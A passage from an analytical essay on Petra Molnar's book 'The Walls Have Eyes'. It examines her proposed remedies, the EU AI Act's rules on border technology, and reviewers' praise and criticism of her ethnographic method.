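Molnar also says that much of this technology does not work, which is somewhat at odds with her claim that it kills people. The headline of her Weizenbaum Institute interview quotes her as saying that it "doesn't actually work at all", but in the interview she says that it often doesn't work.

Both claims can be true. A lie detector does harm when it is wrong. The Arizona towers probably do harm because people expect them to work and so walk around them. The towers fail only in that people keep coming. Some equipment in Greece may affect people's behaviour whether or not anyone is watching the screens.

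But the difference matters for policy. A more accurate lie detector would wrongly accuse fewer people, while better surveillance towers could push people crossing on foot deeper into the desert. Molnar rarely separates these cases, so she can count both success and failure against a tool, which makes it hard to tell what evidence would change her mind.

### The remedies in the book

According to García-Montes and Saunders, the book's final chapter, "Strategies of Resistance", proposes legal action, divestment from the companies involved, and technology designed with or by people on the move.

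Lawyers can challenge individual decisions and sue to find out what a government is using. Breyer's case shows how slow this is, since the first judgment came more than two years after the project ended. The Kenyan challenge to Huduma Namba achieved more because the judges could attach conditions to a scheme that was still under way.

Divestment is meant to deter companies that care about their reputation from doing border work. The book includes workers who refuse to build border tools. Molnar repeated the appeal to Hendrix and cited the protests against Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon's cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. Google fired dozens of employees over those protests in 2024 and kept the contract. Such pressure will probably affect a company like Anduril even less, because its staff know when they join that it makes border and military equipment.

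Projects by fellows of the Migration and Technology Monitor illustrate the design proposal. Grace Gichanga, from South Africa, and Nery Santaella, from Venezuela, have worked on chatbots designed by refugees for refugees. Simon Drotti, from Uganda, is building The Memory Scroll, an online archive where people on the move can tell their own stories, partly as a form of psychological support. These projects may well help the people who use them, but they don't change the towers or visa algorithms. Molnar told Computer Weekly, only half joking, that governments could use AI to help people with all the forms. That modest change would affect far more people than a fellowship can.

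### Bans, moratoria and other proposals

Molnar has made her most direct demands outside the book. Neither García-Montes nor Saunders lists bans among the proposals in its final chapter. In 2023, before the book came out, she and law professor Lorna McGregor wrote a report with the UN human rights office that called for bans and moratoria on the riskiest border technology. In 2025 she wrote in OpenGlobalRights that nobody had yet taken up the report's recommendations.

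In a later interview, she told the Weizenbaum Institute that the Refugee Law Lab was considering lawsuits to obtain a ban or moratorium, or to hold the EU border agency Frontex to account for technology used in pushbacks. She would also spend part of the $70 billion on housing, legal support and language training. In another interview, with Computer Weekly, she suggested local bans, like those on facial recognition in some American cities, but conceded that these would not be enough. Cities can restrict their own police but not a national border agency.

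### What the EU's AI Act does

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, came into force on 1 August 2024. Molnar had hoped it would set a global precedent. Protect Not Surveil, a coalition she belonged to, wanted the EU to ban emotion recognition, automated risk profiling of migrants, and predictions used to stop people from reaching Europe. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a ban on emotion recognition that included border management. The final text kept the ban only for workplaces and schools.

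The EU's AI Act bans employers from using AI to read emotions from the faces of their staff, except for medical or safety reasons, but it does not stop border authorities from doing so to travellers. This difference is better evidence for Molnar's argument than the robot dogs, because lawmakers considered both settings and chose to protect people in only one.

The EU's AI Act places many migration tools in its "high-risk" category. These include lie detectors, software that assesses the risk a traveller poses, and systems that help officials examine asylum and visa applications. Providers must manage risks, check their data and allow for human oversight. Authorities must register the systems, but in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see.

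Molnar told Computer Weekly that exceptions for national security undo these protections at borders. This overstates the exemption, which covers systems used exclusively for national security, defence or military purposes. Ordinary border control is on the Act's high-risk list. Her worry is still reasonable, because governments like to describe migration as a security matter and could try to stretch the exemption.

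The high-risk duties were supposed to apply to these tools from August 2026. A month earlier, an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list, which include migration, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). Border authorities and their suppliers gained another 16 months to comply.

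## How have reviewers judged the book?

Reviewers liked *The Walls Have Eyes*, and several found no faults in it. MIT researcher García-Montes wrote the most searching review, for the journal *Surveillance & Society*, but still thinks scholars and practitioners will find the book useful.

*The Walls Have Eyes* was one of five finalists for English-language nonfiction in Canada's 2024 Governor General's Literary Awards, according to the trade magazine Quill & Quire. A jury of three writers gave the prize to Niigaan Sinclair's *Wînipêk*, about Canada from an Indigenous point of view. The English-language juries considered 978 books across seven categories (Canada Council for the Arts, 2024), so reaching the shortlist was an achievement. However, this is a literary prize, and the jury was not asked to check Molnar's factual claims, such as those about surveillance towers.

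### What they praise

Saunders, who lectures in international relations at the University of St Andrews and studies the ethics of digitised borders, most values the connections Molnar draws between places. In her review for Border Criminologies, a blog at Oxford's law faculty, she writes that readers can read the chapters separately but need the whole book to see how the equipment, the companies and the politics fit together. Narita, who works on community AI education at Bournemouth University, makes much the same point in the journal Refuge, and likes that Molnar names the organisations involved, including Frontex, Palantir and Anduril. Both reviewers welcome Molnar's attack on techno-solutionism, the habit of treating a political problem as one that technology can solve.

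García-Montes and Saunders also point out that the kinds of technology used to control some people's movement make travel easier for others. Passport gates with facial recognition save tourists from queuing, and Global Entry, a US programme, speeds approved travellers through the airport. In a Greek refugee camp, biometrics help to control when people can leave. García-Montes also says the book's fieldwork adds new evidence to research on immigration policing in the EU.

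Several reviewers admire how Molnar treats the people she writes about. García-Montes recommends the book as a model for researchers who work with traumatised people, and says Molnar never loses sight of "migrants' joy and agency". Latina (2025), a law graduate of Lakehead University in Ontario, begins *The Chilling Future of AI and Immigration* with the book's afterword and counts it among the most evocative parts. A Syrian friend of Molnar's wrote it and appears as Zaid Ibrahim, presumably a pseudonym, since Molnar had to remove his real name. Ibrahim, who reached the EU after nine attempts, describes Greek guards and armed men ordering people to undress in the cold, and beating a boy who did not understand a question in English.

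The journalist Athanasiadis, who admired the book in his review for The Markaz Review, concludes that technology is neutral and that only the priorities of its users are not. Molnar might not accept that reading, since she wrote in August 2026 that racial logic is "the key organizing principle of the digital border itself". If Athanasiadis is right, governments could put much of the same equipment to better use. Molnar's final chapter gives his view some support, because it proposes, among other things, that people on the move design their own technology.

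### A friendly audience

No border official, technology supplier or supporter of stricter controls seems to have reviewed the book. Most of the reviewers study migration or surveillance and were already critical of how states police their borders. The journal Refuge is based at York University, as is Molnar's Refugee Law Lab. The reviewers' praise is good evidence that the book is clear, moving and careful with its subjects, but weaker evidence that Molnar is right, because none of them set out to test her facts.

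Some reviewers make Molnar's claims sound stronger than they are. In an opinion column for The Globe Post, *How Technology Helps to Criminalize Migrants*, Lyons (2024) lists Taser-equipped drones and lie detectors among the tools that migrants "now face". In the passage that Publishers Weekly quotes, however, Molnar says only that a start-up called Brinc pitched such a drone. The EU's lie detector never got beyond trials with volunteers. Lyons also says that Molnar witnessed tests on Palestinians in Gaza, although the fieldwork Molnar has described was in the West Bank. Athanasiadis says that Israeli companies sold their products abroad after testing them on Palestinians. Narita makes the more defensible claim that developers *market* their tools as "battle tested".

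Latina reports that at least 650 people were found dead "in the Sonora" in 2021, which cannot be right as stated. The medical examiner whose records cover most of Arizona's desert deaths investigated about 200 sets of remains a year in that period. The 650 appears to be the International Organization for Migration's early count for the entire US–Mexico border. Latina also describes Chinook, a Canadian visa-processing tool, as designed to decide applications, whereas the immigration department says it only displays information for officers and makes no decisions. These errors may be Latina's own or may come from the book. Latina does, however, report the book as saying that border deaths doubled over two decades, a smaller increase than the near tripling Molnar has claimed in an interview.

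The unsigned review in Publishers Weekly calls the book "a grave wake-up call" and picks out robot dogs that took homeless people's temperatures in Hawaii during the pandemic. They are a poor example of such machines spreading from the border, because the Honolulu police had theirs by 2021 and Homeland Security announced its plans for the border only in 2022.

A hostile reviewer would probably also have challenged Molnar's premises. She writes that technology for punitive immigration enforcement is "rooted in the racist, xenophobic, and ethnonationalist vision of immigration", a sentence Latina quotes with approval. Many people who want immigration limits would instead cite housing, wages or public order, and would ask how a state should enforce any limit at all. Molnar's answers are that the present system has colonial origins and that governments should spend the money on legal help and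 on the causes of displacement, but none of these reviewers makes her defend them. Lyons comes closest to a sceptical question, wondering in an aside how Israel's surveillance missed the Hamas attack of October 2023.

### How do the machines work?

Saunders's one reservation is that Molnar does not explain in detail how each technology works. Saunders excuses the omission because official and commercial secrecy often keeps outsiders from finding out how an algorithm reaches a decision or what data it uses.

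That is a fair excuse for many of the systems in the book, but not all. The developers of iBorderCtrl had described their lie detector in detail by 2018, six years before the book came out. A page based on that description would have corrected Molnar's example of the client and the forgotten car colour. It would also have given her a better argument, because the lie detector did badly in the developers' own tests on people it had not been trained on.

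Latina likewise notes that Molnar raises the legal question of who is liable when an automated decision goes wrong, but does not discuss it in depth. Molnar asks whether responsibility lies with the designer, the coder, the immigration officer or the algorithm itself, and whether an algorithm should have legal personality, as a company does. Latina does not hold the lack of depth against her, because the book was not meant as a legal reference work.

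Statutes and judgments are public and Molnar is a lawyer, so secrecy does not excuse her here. Courts had decided too few such cases by 2024 for her to settle the question, but she could have taken one wrongful refusal and shown what the applicant could do about it under existing law. That would also have helped readers judge her claim that border technology operates in a legal vacuum.

### Getting inside the companies

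García-Montes and Athanasiadis point out that Molnar does not get inside the organisations that make border technology. García-Montes says the same of the officials who run it, and considers the problem common in research on the subject. The US government released thousands of pages of technical documents on CBP One, its asylum appointment app, only after the book had come out.

Molnar made good use of the sources she could reach, including official visits, product descriptions and trade fairs where sellers brushed her off. She also rejects the assumption that people on the move can't be experts. She asked the Weizenbaum Institute why anyone should rate a colleague on the move below a scholar who does all their research from a desk.

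People on the move know things that engineers don't. An asylum seeker in Tijuana can say that the app keeps rejecting her photograph and how that has harmed her family. But she can't know how often it rejects other people's photographs, or whether officials knew about the problem when they launched it. To find that out, a researcher needs documents or an insider who will talk. In her 2026 article, Molnar calls for an end to the trade secret protections that let companies hide error rates, and for governments to disclose what they buy. Those changes would probably do more to fill this gap in her evidence than further fieldwork.

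### Too many places?

García-Montes also suggests that a study of so many places might lose the depth and nuance that come with a long stay in one.

The criticism is weak for Greece, where Molnar lived for three years and kept returning to the Samos camp, but stronger for Kenya. According to Latina's summary, the Kenya chapter covers the national ID scheme, refugee camps where people must give fingerprints to get food, and the data of Rohingya refugees, which the UN refugee agency shared with Bangladesh and Bangladesh then shared with Myanmar. Molnar connects these cases through the idea of data colonialism, which means taking data from people in poorer countries, or testing technology on them, for the benefit of richer ones. The idea fits the camps better than the ID scheme, which the Kenyan government introduced for its own residents and purposes. A longer study of Kenya would have had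 more room to explain those purposes.

Saunders admires how Molnar follows Elbit from one country to the next. Molnar could not have done this if she had spent six years in one Greek camp. She loses local detail by moving around, but partly makes up for it with a clearer view of the market.

### Is it too story-driven?

Molnar told the Weizenbaum Institute that people sometimes criticise her work for not being hard science, and for being "too qualitative and too story driven". She replied that she wants people on the move to tell their own stories, and wants those stories to reach policymakers. She told Athanasiadis that many of her intended readers would never open a research report but might identify with a real person.

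The best of the stories also explain what a statistic would leave out, such as what being unregistered does to somebody's life. Latina quotes Ahmed Khalil Kafe, a 73-year-old Nubian born in Nairobi who had served as a policeman and in the presidential guard. In April 2019 he tried to register for Kenya's new ID number, and officials turned him away. Without a number he had trouble voting, paying taxes or even selling his own land, and he called himself "totally a living dead".

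Molnar told Athanasiadis that ethnographies, unlike journalism, "do not strive to be objective", and that her background and blind spots colour everything in the book. In her Author's Note, as quoted by Latina, she admits that others have questioned the validity of her method and calls it "incomplete", with "silences". She also told Athanasiadis that memories are malleable, which is consistent with her defence of her Caribbean client, whose claim failed partly because he could not remember a detail. Readers therefore have good reason to look for corroboration when a story in the book rests on one person's memory, including Molnar's own.

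Molnar's defence of ethnography works well for what she saw and what people told her, but the book also makes causal claims, such as that surveillance towers made crossings deadlier. Stories from the desert cannot establish this. For that she relies on geographers who mapped human remains and modelled the routes, which is the kind of quantitative work her critics find missing from her own. Readers can accept her case for ethnography and still ask for such evidence whenever she says that a machine caused a death.

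Molnar's new book, *Border Necrotechnics*, is more theoretical. It adapts the philosopher Achille Mbembe's idea of necropolitics, the power of a state to expose certain populations to death. In the article that introduces it, Molnar applies the term "border necrotechnics" to the automated systems, databases and surveillance that states and companies use to decide whose lives are "killable, deportable, or indefinitely surveilled". She published it open access so that the communities in it can read it for free. Latina praised *The Walls Have Eyes* for its simple language, and readers who valued that may find the new vocabulary harder to follow.
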